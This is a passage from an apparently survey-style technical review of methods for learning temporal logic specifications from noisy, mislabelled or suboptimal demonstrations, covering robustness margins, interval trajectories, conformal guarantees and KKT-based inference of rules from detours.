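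With full groups, the search would not have reached size 7, because a formula of size 4 such as cooling ∨ (cooling ∧ occupied) would normally fit everything. The program may have allowed changes only where the damage occurred, but the paper does not say whether it was given the location. If it was, each group in the fourth case had three members, and the test assumed that the user already knew which sensor had failed and when.

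### Six further patterns

Fahim and colleagues also tested six common patterns with two propositions, *p* and *q*. The damage was limited to one reading in the first five patterns and four in the last, and κ ranged from 0.14 to 0.25.

| True rule | Modified MaxSAT learner | Trace-group learner |
|---|---|---|
| **G**(q → **G** p) | q → **G** p, 1.3 s | **G**(q → p), 4.3 s |
| **F** q → (¬p **U** q) | (p → q) **U** q, 6 s | ¬p **U** q, 23.5 s |
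| **G** ¬p | ¬p, 2 s | ¬p, 7.1 s |
| (**G** ¬p) ∨ **F**(p ∧ **F** q) | q → **X** p, 1.7 s | (q → p) **U** p, 5.2 s |
| **F** p | p, 0.05 s | p, 0.05 s |
| **F** q → (p **U** q) | p **U** q, 1.04 s | p **U** q, 30.5 s |

The trace-group learner never returned the exact rule. The paper reports that it recovered part of the temporal relationship in five of the six cases, although only four of its formulas contain a temporal operator.

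Its advantage over the modified MaxSAT learner is also smaller than it looks. The two programs returned the same formula for three of the patterns. Their formulas for the second pattern are written differently but are equivalent, because before the first *q*, "if *p* then *q*" can hold only if *p* is false. The results differ in meaning only on the remaining two patterns.

The trace-group learner did better on the first pattern. Its formula wrongly accepts 8% of all eight-step traces that break the true rule, compared with 49% for the modified MaxSAT learner's formula, and neither formula rejects a trace that obeys the rule. The result on the fourth pattern is less clear. The trace-group learner's formula wrongly accepts fewer traces that break the rule (25%, compared with 62.5%) but wrongly rejects more traces that obey it (33%, compared with 25%).

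Fahim and colleagues conclude that their formulas tend to be logically closer to the true specification. The comparison with the original MaxSAT learner supports this well, but some of the improvement comes from the user's list rather than from trace groups. Compared with the modified learner, the trace-group learner did clearly better on one of the six patterns, had a mixed result on another and tied on the other four. It took longer on all but one of the six. They call their results preliminary and leave a formal measure of distance from the true formula to future work.

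### Intervals instead of single signals

Five years earlier, *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Baharisangari, Gaglione et al., 2021) had made the opposite choice for numerical signals. It replaces each signal with an interval trajectory, which has a lower and an upper bound at every step and contains every signal that stays within them. An STL formula fits an accepted interval trajectory only if every signal inside satisfies it, and fits a rejected one only if every signal inside violates it.

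A perfect formula exists if, for every pair of one accepted and one rejected trajectory, there is a step at which their intervals do not overlap. The proof places a threshold halfway between the two intervals for each pair, then combines the resulting conditions with "and" and "or", much as Neider and Gavran do for exact traces.

When intervals overlap, the program looks for the formula that maximises the lowest score in the data set. Each trajectory's score is the smallest robustness margin of any signal inside it, using the negated formula for rejected trajectories. In the paper's example, an accepted value lies between 4 and 9, a rejected value lies between 1 and 6, and the formula has the form *x* > *c*. The worst accepted value gives a margin of 4 − *c* and the worst rejected value gives *c* − 6. Raising *c* increases the second margin and reduces the first, so the best choice is *c*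 = 5, where both are −1. The negative score means that no single threshold classifies every possible pair of values correctly.

Baharisangari and colleagues tested this on ten small generated data sets, with up to three interval trajectories per label and at most ten steps. The best worst-case margin was positive for two of the five separable sets, zero for the other three and negative for all five sets with overlaps. Encoding the intervals directly took at most a hundredth of the time needed by a MaxSMT learner that received 200 sampled signals from each interval. On data from the ball-pushing robot, the margins were negative for all four strategies, so none of the formulas held in the worst case. The tests measured speed and margins, but not whether the program could recover a known rule from damaged signals.

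The calculation can also be too pessimistic. To score "A or B", the program finds the worst margin for A and the worst for B, then takes the larger, although the two worst cases may come from different signals. For example, if *x* lies between 4 and 9, every possible value satisfies "*x* > 5 or *x* < 6" with a margin of at least 0.5. The program computes −1 for the first part and −3 for the second, so it scores the whole formula −1. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) proves that bounds computed this way always contain the true margin but are often wider than necessary.

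### Some member or every member

Suppose the site limits its delivery carts to 10 km/h, and their speedometers are accurate to within 1 km/h. A driver who kept to the limit has a highest reading of 9.6, so her true top speed was between 8.6 and 10.6. If every speed in that range must satisfy the rule, the learner rejects the true rule because of a compliant driver, since 10.6 is over the limit. Another driver has a highest reading of 10.6 and really was going that fast. If only one possible speed must satisfy the rule, the learner accepts her as compliant, because her top speed could have been as low as 9.6.

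The same thing happens with trace groups. When *k* = 1, the group for the compliant trace {}, {scan}, {enter} includes a trace with no scan, so requiring every member to fit would exclude the strict rule on all seventeen ordinary visits.

*Uncertain data in learning* (Destercke, 2022) describes the general version of this choice. The optimistic approach scores a model on the most favourable value in each set of possible data, and the pessimistic approach scores it on the least favourable. In Destercke's example, training a simple classifier both ways on the same data produced perpendicular decision boundaries. *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations* (2013) points out that the optimistic approach also produces a guess about the data, because fitting the model selects the most plausible value in each set. In the storeroom, the selected value is the learner's reconstruction of the visit,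 which a person could compare with camera footage.

Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, train a classifier on both criteria and use the gap between its two predictions to measure uncertainty. Baird and colleagues' method returns "undefined" if the computed bounds allow a formula to be either true or false, which would be a reasonable result for both cart drivers.

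Destercke also describes a weighted average over the possible values, which is closer to the Bayesian methods. For trace groups, the likelihood of an observed trace would be

P(observed | φ) = Σ P(observed | *w*) · P(*w* | φ),

where the sum covers every trace *w* that might really have happened. If recording errors are rare, each correction then lowers the likelihood, and twenty early entries count against the strict rule far more than one does. In Fahim and colleagues' method, up to *k* corrections per trace cost nothing, and needing one more makes the whole group a misfit.

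Apart from the tolerance κ, their noise model therefore assumes that every accepted demonstrator complied, that at most *k* readings in each trace are wrong, and that the user knows *k*. Similarly, Wang and Chau's theoretical guarantee holds only if the true answer is in the set supplied to the learner.

Some of the faults that Fahim and colleagues mention don't fit this model well. If the recorder loses a step, the trace becomes shorter, and Hamming distance only compares traces of equal length. A fast clock shifts every scan by the same amount, but the model allows a different correction for each trace. For numerical signals, *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) describes a monitoring method that separates a constant unknown offset from noise that varies between readings. A trace learner with a shared offset could reject corrections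 that make the same clock ten seconds fast on one visit and accurate on the next.

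## Scoring how far a signal is from satisfying the rule: robustness margins in STL

When a demonstration is a series of numbers, such as a van's speed over time, a learner can use the robustness margin to measure how far the demonstration is from satisfying the rule. A program that only counts violations discards this information. For instance, the STL version of the MaxSAT learner penalises a driver who exceeds the limit by 0.1 km/h as much as one who doubles it.

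### Computing the margin

An STL formula starts from predicates, which compare a signal with a number, such as "speed < 30". "Always" and "eventually" then carry time windows, so **G**[0,5] φ requires φ to hold at every moment of the next five seconds, and **F**[0,5] φ requires it to hold at least once. Kong, Jones and Belta (2017), in *Temporal Logics for Learning and Detection of Anomalous Behavior*, compute the margin of a formula from the margins of its parts:

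- The margin of "x < c" is c − x, and the margin of "x ≥ c" is x − c.
- The margin of φ ∧ ψ is the smaller of the two margins.
- The margin of φ ∨ ψ is the larger of the two.
- The margin of **G** φ is the smallest margin φ has anywhere in the window.
- The margin of **F** φ is the largest margin φ has anywhere in the window.

A signal satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if its margin is negative. If the margin is zero, satisfaction depends on whether the comparison is strict.

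Suppose a van must stay below 30 km/h for five seconds after it passes the gate, and slow to below 5 km/h at some point between seconds 3 and 5. The formula is **G**[0,5](speed < 30) ∧ **F**[3,5](speed < 5). One van's speeds, from second 0 to second 5, are 22, 27, 24, 12, 6 and 3. The "always" part has a margin of 3, because the highest speed was 27. The "eventually" part has margins of −7, −1 and 2 at its three readings, and takes the largest, 2. The whole formula takes the smaller of 3 and 2, so its margin is 2. If the van had reached 31 instead of 27, the "always" part and the whole formula would both have had a margin of −1.

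In *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data*, Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017) interpret the margin as a tolerance for measurement noise. With a margin of 2 km/h, every reading could be off by less than that without changing whether the van satisfied the formula. Baharisangari and colleagues relied on the same property when they scored whole intervals of possible signals.

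The margin can understate how much a signal would have to change to satisfy the formula, and it can differ between logically equivalent formulas. Kong and colleagues give the example of "x is at least 1 and below 1" and "x is at least 2 and below 2". No signal can satisfy either formula, so the two are logically equivalent, but a signal that stays at 0 has a margin of −1 for the first and −2 for the second.

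### From a margin to a noise model

A simpler example is the rule "speed stays below *c*", applied to five drivers with peak speeds of 27, 29, 30.5, 31 and 45 km/h. Each driver's margin ρ is *c* minus the peak speed. At *c* = 30, three drivers violate the rule, and a Boolean count weights their violations equally. The other columns show three ways of turning ρ into a penalty.

| Peak speed | Margin | Mistakes | Slack, max(0, −ρ) | Squared slack | Exponential, exp(−ρ) |
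|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 30.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 31 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 45 | −15 | 1 | 15 | 225 | 3.3 million |

The slack, or hinge, penalty is zero for compliant drivers and proportional to the excess for the others. A stricter version, max(0, *m* − ρ), also penalizes drivers who comply by less than a chosen amount *m*. The exponential penalty grows so fast that the worst driver accounts for almost the entire total.

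To get a likelihood, a designer can make the probability of a signal proportional to exp(βρ), where β controls how quickly larger violations become less probable. With β = 1, exceeding the limit by 0.5 km/h is about two million times as probable as exceeding it by 15 km/h. This assumes that people aim to follow the rule and miss by small amounts more often than by large ones. The model suits a driver who brakes a moment too late or a slightly inaccurate speedometer, but not a driver who goes 45 km/h to get an injured colleague to hospital or a sensor that occasionally records meaningless values.

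A designer cannot learn a speed limit *c* by using exp(βρ) as written. For this rule, exp(βρ) equals exp(β*c*) × exp(−β × peak speed). The first factor is the same for every signal, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1, leaving the data equally probable under every limit. Without this scaling, the score always improves as *c* rises, so the best-scoring limit is infinite.

One solution is to stop rewarding the margin once it is positive. Every compliant signal then has weight 1, and a violating signal has weight exp(βρ). If all peak speeds would otherwise be equally likely, the weights add up to *c* + 1/β, and each driver's probability density is the weight divided by this total. Raising the limit makes every compliant driver less probable, which is the size principle again. With β = 1, a limit of 45 leads a limit of 31 by 12.2 nats, because exceeding the limit by 14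 km/h is so improbable. With β = 0.1, violators exceed the limit by 10 km/h on average, and the limit of 31 leads by less than 0.1 nats. The choice of β therefore matters as much here as ε did in the fork and spoon example.

### How one fast driver changes the limit

A simpler learner might score each possible limit by adding one point per km/h, to keep the limit tight, to the sum of the drivers' squared slacks, and then choose the limit with the lowest total. For the five drivers, that limit is 44.5 km/h. Without the fastest driver it would be 30.5, so one driver out of five raises it by 14 km/h. If that driver had gone at 60, the limit would be 59.5.

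If the learner caps the penalty at 10 points per driver, every excess above about 3.2 km/h receives the same penalty. The learner then chooses a limit of 30.5 km/h whether the fastest driver went at 45 or 60. A capped penalty scores near misses by their margin and treats gross violations somewhat like errors with a fixed probability.

The cap also needs tuning. With a cap of 15 points, raising the limit to 44.5 gives a lower total penalty than treating the fastest driver as a gross violator. With a cap of 7, the total penalty is lowest at a limit of zero, which treats all five drivers as gross violators.

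When slack is not squared, raising the limit by 1 km/h reduces the slack penalty by the same amount for each violator, regardless of the excess. If each km/h in the limit adds a penalty of 1.5 points, the best limit is 31, however fast the fifth driver went. If it adds 0.5 points, the best limit rises to the fifth driver's speed, 45.

### Margins as a guide to the search

The first use of margins in learning whole STL formulas had more to do with optimisation than with noise. A count of mistakes stays the same as a threshold moves, then jumps when the threshold passes a signal, so it gives an optimiser no direction to follow. Kong, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data*, therefore replaced the count with a loss based on the margin. Given *N* signals with labels *pᵢ*, their program minimises

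(1/*N*) Σ loss(*pᵢ*, ρ(φ, *sᵢ*)) + λ × length(φ),

where *sᵢ* is a signal, length is the number of predicates in the formula, and λ is the price of each one. Without that price, they warn, the formula could become as complex as the data.

The running example is a rancher who tracks cattle by GPS. Most of the herd reaches the new grazing ground, but some animals wander onto a neighbour's land, presumably through a gap in the fence. The program looks for a formula of the form "if a cow stays in this area for a while, it will soon be on the neighbour's land". It fits the boundaries of the area along with the formula's other numbers, so the farmhands can see where to look for the gap.

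The program chooses the form of the formula by searching a graph of candidates, in which stricter formulas lead to more permissive ones. If a formula fits badly, the search can move to a more permissive one and adjust its numbers. The 2017 version also handles unlabelled data by looking for a formula that describes normal behaviour and treating signals that don't satisfy it as anomalies. Kong and colleagues assume that no signal can be both normal and anomalous, but they allow for measurement noise in the recorded output. Nenzi and colleagues report that this work used a support vector machine to set the numbers. Support vector machines usually rely on the hinge penalty.

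*A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification Using Signal Temporal Logic* (Bombara, Vasile and colleagues, 2016) builds the formula one test at a time. Ordinary decision tree methods choose the test that makes the labels in each branch as pure as possible. The paper extends the usual purity measures to include the margin, so the choice of test can also depend on how clearly it separates the signals.

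### Average margin relative to spread

Nenzi and colleagues work with labels from human experts and expect the data to be limited and noisy. Their program, ROGE, scores a formula by

(mean margin of good signals − mean margin of bad signals) / (SD of good + SD of bad),

where SD is the standard deviation of the margins. A high score means that the two groups are far apart compared with the variation within each group. A signal just on the wrong side of the boundary barely affects the score.

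Because the score uses averages, one gross error can distort it badly. Suppose the accepted drivers have peak speeds of 27, 29, 30.5 and 31, and the rejected drivers 38, 40 and 42. The rule "speed stays below *c*" scores 3.3. If a reviewer then mistakenly accepts a driver who reached 45, the score falls to 0.9, and a rule about something else might score higher.

The value of *c* does not affect this score, because changing it moves every margin by the same amount. ROGE first finds the best formula, then shifts its thresholds so that the average margin is positive for good signals and negative for bad ones. Any shift that puts zero between the two averages meets this condition.

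The program searches for the form of the formula with a genetic algorithm, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's did, and fits the numbers for each candidate separately. A penalty is meant to discourage long formulas. (As printed, the penalty gets smaller as the formula gets longer, so the program presumably uses a different expression.)

Nenzi and colleagues compared ROGE with the decision-tree method on two data sets. One contained 2,000 artificial ship tracks, half of them anomalous. In tenfold cross-validation, ROGE misclassified none of the ships, while the decision tree misclassified about 1%. One of ROGE's formulas required a ship's second coordinate to stay above 22.46 until its first coordinate fell to 31.65 or less. The decision tree's formula for the same data had nine temporal clauses.

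The second data set contained 288 breaths from a patient on a ventilator, half of them attempts to inhale that failed to trigger the machine. ROGE misclassified 17% and the decision tree 23%. When the researchers used complete breaths and rescaled them to the same duration, the error rates fell to 5% and 7%, so much of the original error came from how they had cut and aligned the recordings. The results of both experiments show that the score is useful for classification, but they do not measure its tolerance for noise, because neither experiment added wrong labels or corrupted signals in known amounts.

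### Tight limits from accepted signals

When the data contain only accepted signals, maximising the margin leads to useless rules. *TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that slows to 8 within six seconds of starting a turn. The rule "slows to 8 or less" has a margin of 0, "slows to 10 or less" has a margin of 2, and "slows to 1,000 or less" has a margin of 992, so the rule that describes the driving least accurately scores highest.

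Their program, TeLEx, looks for a rule that all the signals satisfy, but only just. The user supplies the form of the formula and leaves some of its numbers blank. For a predicate with margin *r*, TeLEx computes

1/(*r* + e^(−*br*)) − e^(−*r*),

where *b* controls the sharpness of the peak. This score is negative if the signal violates the predicate and zero at the boundary. It rises quickly to a peak and then falls as the margin grows. Other factors favour longer windows for "always" and shorter ones for "eventually", since these also make a rule more demanding. TeLEx then picks the numbers that maximise the lowest score among the signals.

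The curve is smooth, so the program can follow its slope to the best parameter values. On an artificial signal with up to 24 parameters to fit, following the slope was 30 to 100 times faster than a search without slopes, which failed to finish within an hour once there were more than 18 parameters. The learned bounds had margins of only 0.02 to 0.12.

TeLEx uses margins but does not allow for errors. The rule must hold on every signal, so for the five drivers it would return a limit just above 45. Jha and colleagues also ran it on 221 seconds of recorded driving from a public data set, and it learned that the speed stayed at or below 22.01 whenever the steering angle was above 0.2 in either direction. The margin was 0.004, so a single moment in the recording effectively set this limit. They suggest extracting such rules from good manual driving and enforcing them on autonomous cars. If the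 human driver had taken one corner too fast, the learned limit could allow the autonomous car to take every corner at that speed.

In another test, TeLEx found that two simulated guards always stayed at least 4.998 units apart. The learned formula described the data accurately, but the guards were not following a rule to keep their distance. The gap resulted from each guard going to the nearest intruder.

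The need for a template remains a limitation. In a comparison, *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) applied TeLEx to 20 paths around an obstacle, ten on each side. The user had to write three successive templates. The first set bounds on one coordinate, and the last used a pair of boxes covering different parts of the path.

### A guarantee about labels

None of these scores is the probability that the formula will classify a new signal correctly. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) obtains a guarantee from conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Its classifier builds on *TLINet* (2024), a neural network that learns the structure of an STL formula and its numerical parameters together.

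After training the classifier, they set aside signals for calibration. One part of these signals determines the width of an uncertain band around a margin of zero. Each remaining signal gets a score of 0 if its margin is on the correct side of the band for its label, 1 if it falls inside the band, and a large number M if it is on the wrong side. For a new signal, the program works out what the score would be under each possible label. It keeps a label if

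(number of calibration signals with at least that score + 1) / (*n* + 1) > α,

where *n* is the number of scored calibration signals and α is the error rate that the user will accept.

Suppose that of 99 calibration signals, 90 score 0, five score 1 and four score M. A new van stays well below the limit. Labeling it "accepted" would give it a score of 0 and a fraction of 100/100, while labeling it "rejected" would give it a score of M and a fraction of 5/100. At α = 0.1, the program returns only "accepted". At α = 0.01, it returns both labels, because the formula has been wrong too often to rule out "rejected" at that level of confidence.

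The set contains the signal's label with probability at least 1 − α if the new and calibration signals are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This guarantee holds even for a poor formula, although such a formula will often produce sets with both labels.

This guarantee covers the label the reviewer would record, whether or not it is correct. If reviewers mislabel 5% of signals, both in the calibration data and afterwards, a 90% guarantee for recorded labels implies only an 85% guarantee for correct ones. Wrong labels also make the sets less informative, because a correct classification of a mislabelled signal counts as an error. In the example, all four scores of M might come from the reviewer's mistakes. The method cannot identify which labels are wrong, and the paper does not test it on mislabelled data.

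The guarantee also holds only on average over all signals. If 5% of trips are emergencies and α is 0.1, the program could get every emergency wrong and still meet its target.

(The printed definition of the band has a further problem. It takes a minimum in which every misclassified signal counts as zero, so one wrong label could shrink the band to nothing. The accompanying text says to use only correctly classified signals, which avoids this.)

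Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms, with 2,000 labelled trajectories for each of two tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a block in a basket without violating a constraint. Training with conformal prediction reduced the misclassification rate from 1.25% to 0.5%. In the second task, the robot had to put block A in the basket and then block B, and the rate fell from 5.4% to 2.2%.

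However, the formula for the second task only requires block A to stay in a certain area during the later part of the trajectory, and does not mention block B. Li and colleagues explain that the position of block A was enough to classify the data, and describe the formula as "simplified yet sufficient". But a robot that used the formula as a specification could leave block B on the table. The coverage guarantee does not rule this out, because it does not require the formula to match the true specification.

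### Ranking demonstrations when the rule is known

*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) starts with formulas written by the user instead of inferring them from demonstrations. It uses the formulas' robustness margins to determine how much a robot should learn from each imperfect demonstration. Because the formulas are fixed, a violation can only lower a demonstration's rank.

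The user divides the formulas into hard requirements, such as avoiding obstacles, and soft ones, such as reaching a goal quickly. A graph records which requirements depend on others. In the main grid example, avoiding obstacles comes first, reaching the goal depends on it, and speed depends on both. The method gives these requirements initial weights of 3, 2 and 1, then converts them to about 67%, 24% and 9%. A demonstration's score is the weighted sum of its margins.

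The program then turns the scores into rewards. It rewards every state in a good demonstration, with larger rewards closer to the goal. If a demonstration breaks a hard requirement, the program penalizes only the states where the violation happens, because the rest of the path may still be useful. It adds up the rewards, giving more weight to higher-ranked demonstrations, and the robot learns a policy from the total. During training, the robot also checks its partial paths against the hard requirements.

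On a five-by-five grid, the method used three demonstrations, compared with 70 for maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. On an eight-by-eight grid with holes in the ice, it used five, compared with 800. Some of its demonstrations were bad, while the other method received only optimal ones. The results show how useful a written specification is, but the comparison is uneven because the other method had to infer the task from demonstrations alone.

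The margins also rank mistakes less well here than the general method suggests. The obstacle rule requires a distance of at least 1, and a robot that hits an obstacle is at distance 0, so its margin is −1 whether it hits one obstacle or five. The speed formula, as printed, requires only that the clock reads no more than a target time at some moment. Every demonstration satisfies this at the start, with the same margin, so the formula cannot distinguish a fast path from a slow one.

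### Units, single moments and serious breaches

Margins for different quantities have different units, but "and" and "or" compare them as plain numbers. Suppose a driver must stay below 30 km/h and at least 2 metres from pedestrians, but reaches 31 km/h and passes someone at 1.5 metres. The margins are −1 and −0.5, so the speeding determines the score. If speed is measured in metres per second, its margin is −0.28, and the distance determines the score instead. ROGE's formula for ineffective breaths contains such a comparison, since it joins a condition on air flow with one on the rate at which the flow changes.

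Puranic and colleagues suggest passing each margin through a function such as tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. This stops large margins from dominating, but small margins still depend on the units. Li and colleagues prove that their three-level score does not change if every margin is multiplied by the same positive number. Converting only the speeds from km/h to metres per second rescales some margins and not others, so it could still change the score.

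Another objection is that the margin can depend on a single moment, because it is computed with minimums and maximums. A driver who reaches 31 km/h for one second has the same margin as one who drives at 31 km/h for an hour, although Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost would differ between them. One faulty reading can also make a perfect demonstration score as a large violation.

Jha and colleagues mention an alternative in which "always" takes the average margin instead of the smallest. This reduces the influence of a single reading but can hide a real violation. If a van has nine readings of 20 km/h and one of 45, its average margin under a limit of 30 is 7.5, so it appears to comply. *TLINet* cites a 2019 method called arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, which avoids this by counting compliant readings as zero in the average when there is any violation. The van then scores −1.5, which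 correctly indicates a violation but is less extreme than its smallest margin, −15.

A small numerical breach can also be more serious than a large one. A crane load that comes 10 centimetres too close to a power line may kill someone, while a van going 15 km/h over the limit on an empty road may harm nobody. For planning, the designer can make the power-line clearance a hard requirement or give it a larger weight. Weighted STL, which *TLINet* also cites, lets users write such preferences into the formula.

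Inferring a rule from imperfect demonstrations depends on how often people miss by a given amount. Crane operators may take so much care near power lines that a 10-centimetre breach is rarer than a 15 km/h speeding violation. Using a single β for both rules would treat the speeding violation as rarer. The designer could instead divide each margin by the size of a typical miss for that rule, perhaps 5 km/h for speed and 2 centimetres for the crane. The speeding violation then has a scaled margin of −3 and the crane breach −5. The units cancel, so measuring speed in metres per second instead of km/h would not change the comparison. But this scaling requires a good estimate of the typical miss for every rule, and a few demonstrations that mostly comply provide little evidence about that.

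## Demonstrators who obey the rule but take a costly route

Robustness margins help with demonstrators who narrowly miss a rule. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) instead models a demonstrator who always satisfies the specification and tries to do so at low cost, for example by taking a short path, but may not find the lowest-cost way. A noisily rational demonstrator, by contrast, sometimes takes an action that breaks the rule.

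This assumption replaces the rejected traces that other learners use. A demonstrator with no rule to follow would have no reason to go out of her way, so an unexplained detour is evidence of a rule. The learner is given the start, the goal, how the robot moves and the number of propositions. Each proposition stands for a region, such as "the gripper is inside this box". The learner may have to infer the regions, the formula and some weights in the cost function. *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) added a test on a real robot arm and a way to estimate how inefficient a demonstrator is.

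### How a detour reveals an edge

Suppose a worker pushes a cart across an empty hall to a storeroom 8 metres away. She heads for a point 3 metres to the left of the halfway mark and turns there, so each leg is 5 metres long and her route is 10 metres. If she had turned *y* metres to the left, her route would have been 2√(16 + *y*²) metres. At *y* = 3, turning 10 centimetres closer to the straight line would have saved about 12 centimetres. Someone who wanted a short route would have done that unless something prevented it.

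The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions express this reasoning as equations, which hold for a route that no small permitted change can shorten. Suppose a forbidden patch of floor stretches from the right-hand wall to *b* metres left of the halfway mark, so the rule requires *y* ≥ *b*. The multiplier λ measures how strongly the rule pushes her away from a shorter route. There are four conditions:

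- Feasibility: she obeyed the rule, so *b* ≤ 3.
- Non-negativity: λ ≥ 0, because the rule can only push her away from the patch.
- Complementary slackness: λ(3 − *b*) = 0, so the rule pushes her only if she is right at the edge.
- Stationarity: 1.2 − λ = 0, so the push balances the 1.2 metres she would save per metre moved.

The last condition gives λ = 1.2, and the third then gives *b* = 3, so the patch must end exactly where she turned. If she had walked straight across, there would have been no saving to balance, so λ would be zero and the patch could end anywhere to the right of her route.

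The same equations would hold if she had to visit a region starting 3 metres to the left. The conditions locate an edge, and the formula determines whether she was avoiding the region or visiting it.

The full program includes these equations for every recorded position. In the experiments the regions are boxes, so the unknowns are the positions of their sides, and several boxes often fit. To check whether a point must be inside the region, the program is solved with the point constrained to be outside. If no solution exists, the point is inside every box that fits.

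People rarely satisfy such equations exactly, so Chou and colleagues minimise the total error in complementary slackness and stationarity instead of requiring it to be zero. This may still misplace an edge. If the patch ends at 2 metres and a cautious worker stays a metre away from it, the equations hold exactly with the edge at 3 metres. The researchers acknowledge that the recovered regions can be sensitive to suboptimality, and they leave risk-related suboptimality to future work.

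### Cheaper routes that nobody took

The KKT conditions compare a route only with slight variations of it. To learn the formula's structure, the program also compares the demonstration with entirely different routes. It assumes that a demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times as much as the cheapest compliant route, where δ is the allowed suboptimality. Any route that costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must then break the true specification, so a candidate formula that permits such a route is wrong.

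For the worker's 10-metre route, this test alone has the following consequences.

| Allowed suboptimality δ | Every shorter route breaks the rule | How far left the patch must reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m | 3 m |
| 0.05 | 9.52 m | at least 2.58 m |
| 0.1 | 9.09 m | at least 2.16 m |
| 0.2 | 8.33 m | at least 1.17 m |
| 0.25 or more | 8 m or less | there may be no patch |

If the worker's routes are nearly optimal, her detour is strong evidence that the straight route crosses a forbidden patch. If she might travel up to a quarter farther than necessary, the detour is no evidence at all, because she could have taken it even if the straight route were allowed.

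To search for a formula, Chou and colleagues adapt Neider and Gavran's encoding. The search works as follows:

1. The solver proposes a formula, with regions, that every demonstration satisfies and every trajectory on a rejected list violates.
2. For each demonstration, a planner looks for a trajectory that satisfies the proposed formula and is cheaper than δ allows.
3. If the planner finds one, the program adds it to the rejected list and returns to step 1. Otherwise it returns the formula.

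When no formula of the current size remains, the program adds a node. These rejections follow from the assumption about cost, so they are only as reliable as δ. DISS, in contrast, invents labels that it can later abandon.

An optional condition called spec-optimality removes many weak formulas before the planner has to rule them out. If a demonstrator went out of her way to touch a region, her demonstration must violate the formula once that contact is removed. For example, the condition rejects "visit A or B" if she went out of her way to visit both, because she could have skipped either one.

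Costs cannot distinguish two formulas that have the same lowest-cost route. In the storeroom example, if the badge reader is on the way to the door, the lowest-cost way to satisfy "scan at some point" is to scan before entering. The seventeen ordinary visits would then fit the loose rule as well as the strict one, however efficient the visitors were.

### Choosing the allowance

If δ is too small, the program can reject the true formula even when every demonstrator obeyed it. Suppose the patch ends at 2 metres, so the shortest legal route is 8.94 metres. The worker's 10-metre route is 12% longer. With δ = 0.05, the program treats every route below 9.52 metres as illegal, so it rejects the true rule, which permits the 8.94-metre route. If δ is too large, the program also accepts weaker formulas. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend slightly overestimating δ.

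They estimate δ by having the demonstrator repeat the task. They fit a Weibull distribution to the costs, use its lower limit as an estimate of the lowest possible cost, and compare this with the cost of the best demonstration. In a simulated test with 25 demonstrations, the lowest cost was 3.274 and the true minimum was 3.25. The fitted minimum, lowered to allow for uncertainty, was 3.248. This gave an estimate of 0.008 for δ, just above the true value of 0.007.

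The fit estimates inefficiency from differences between attempts, so it cannot detect a habit that all the attempts share. If the worker always swings left out of habit, her routes will all be close to 10 metres, and so will the fitted minimum. The estimate of δ will be near zero, and the learner will infer a forbidden patch that does not exist. The fork-before-spoon problem can therefore also occur in a method that does not use the size principle.

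Chou and colleagues argue that the formula's structure is less sensitive to δ than the regions are, because formulas tend to fall into a few groups whose members have the same minimum cost. If the only candidates for the hall were "no patch" and "a patch reaching 3 metres", the method would select the patch for any δ below 0.25.

### What the guarantees require

Chou and colleagues prove that the search returns a formula under which every demonstration is optimal, if such a formula exists, and that no shorter formula would do. (The printed corollary about length mentions only satisfaction, but its proof also requires optimality.) The proof has three conditions:

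- the planner always finds a cheaper trajectory if there is one;
- each demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions exactly, given its high-level plan;
- the true formula, regions and cost function are within the search space.

The result may not be the true formula, since several formulas can make the same demonstrations optimal. If the cost function is unknown, the search may also never finish. A separate theorem shows that if the formula's structure and the cost function are known and the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal, the program is correct whenever it certifies that a point is inside or outside a region.

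These guarantees do not fully cover the human demonstrations, whose suboptimality can violate the second condition. The fast planner that Chou and colleagues use for complex robots does not meet the first condition, because it can miss a better trajectory.

### Tests in simulation and on a robot arm

In the first comparison, the learner was given the formula and one side of a box that a robot had detoured to visit, and it recovered the box exactly. TeLEx, which searches for a tight fit and ignores cost, returned different boxes on different runs. In the other tests, the learner also had to find the formula.

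| Task | Demonstrations | Suboptimality | Given in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit mug, coffee machine and goal in order | 2, on different floor plans | none stated | regions | true formula |
| Simulated arm fills and delivers a cup | 2, by people in virtual reality | δ = 0.7 | approximate regions | true formula on the third attempt, about 30 minutes each |
| Quadrotor inspects a building | up to 4, simulated | none: routes minimise the cost | range of cost weights | right structure from 2 demonstrations; exact regions and weights from 4 |
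| Arm packs and delivers groceries | 1, in virtual reality | δ = 0.1 | regions and cost function | true formula on the 14th attempt, 5 minutes in total |

The first task shows why varied demonstrations matter. On one floor plan, the most efficient route already passed the coffee machine before the goal, so the learner missed the rule about their order. On the other, the robot had to double back to the coffee machine, and the learner inferred the rule from this detour.

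The cup task had the least efficient demonstrations. If the program used the stated value of 0.7 as its allowance, the learner could detect a missing rule only by finding a counterexample that broke the rule and cost at least 41% less than the demonstration. It succeeded, so following the rules in this task must have added a lot to the cost. The learner could not have learned a rule that added only 20% to the cost from the same demonstrators.

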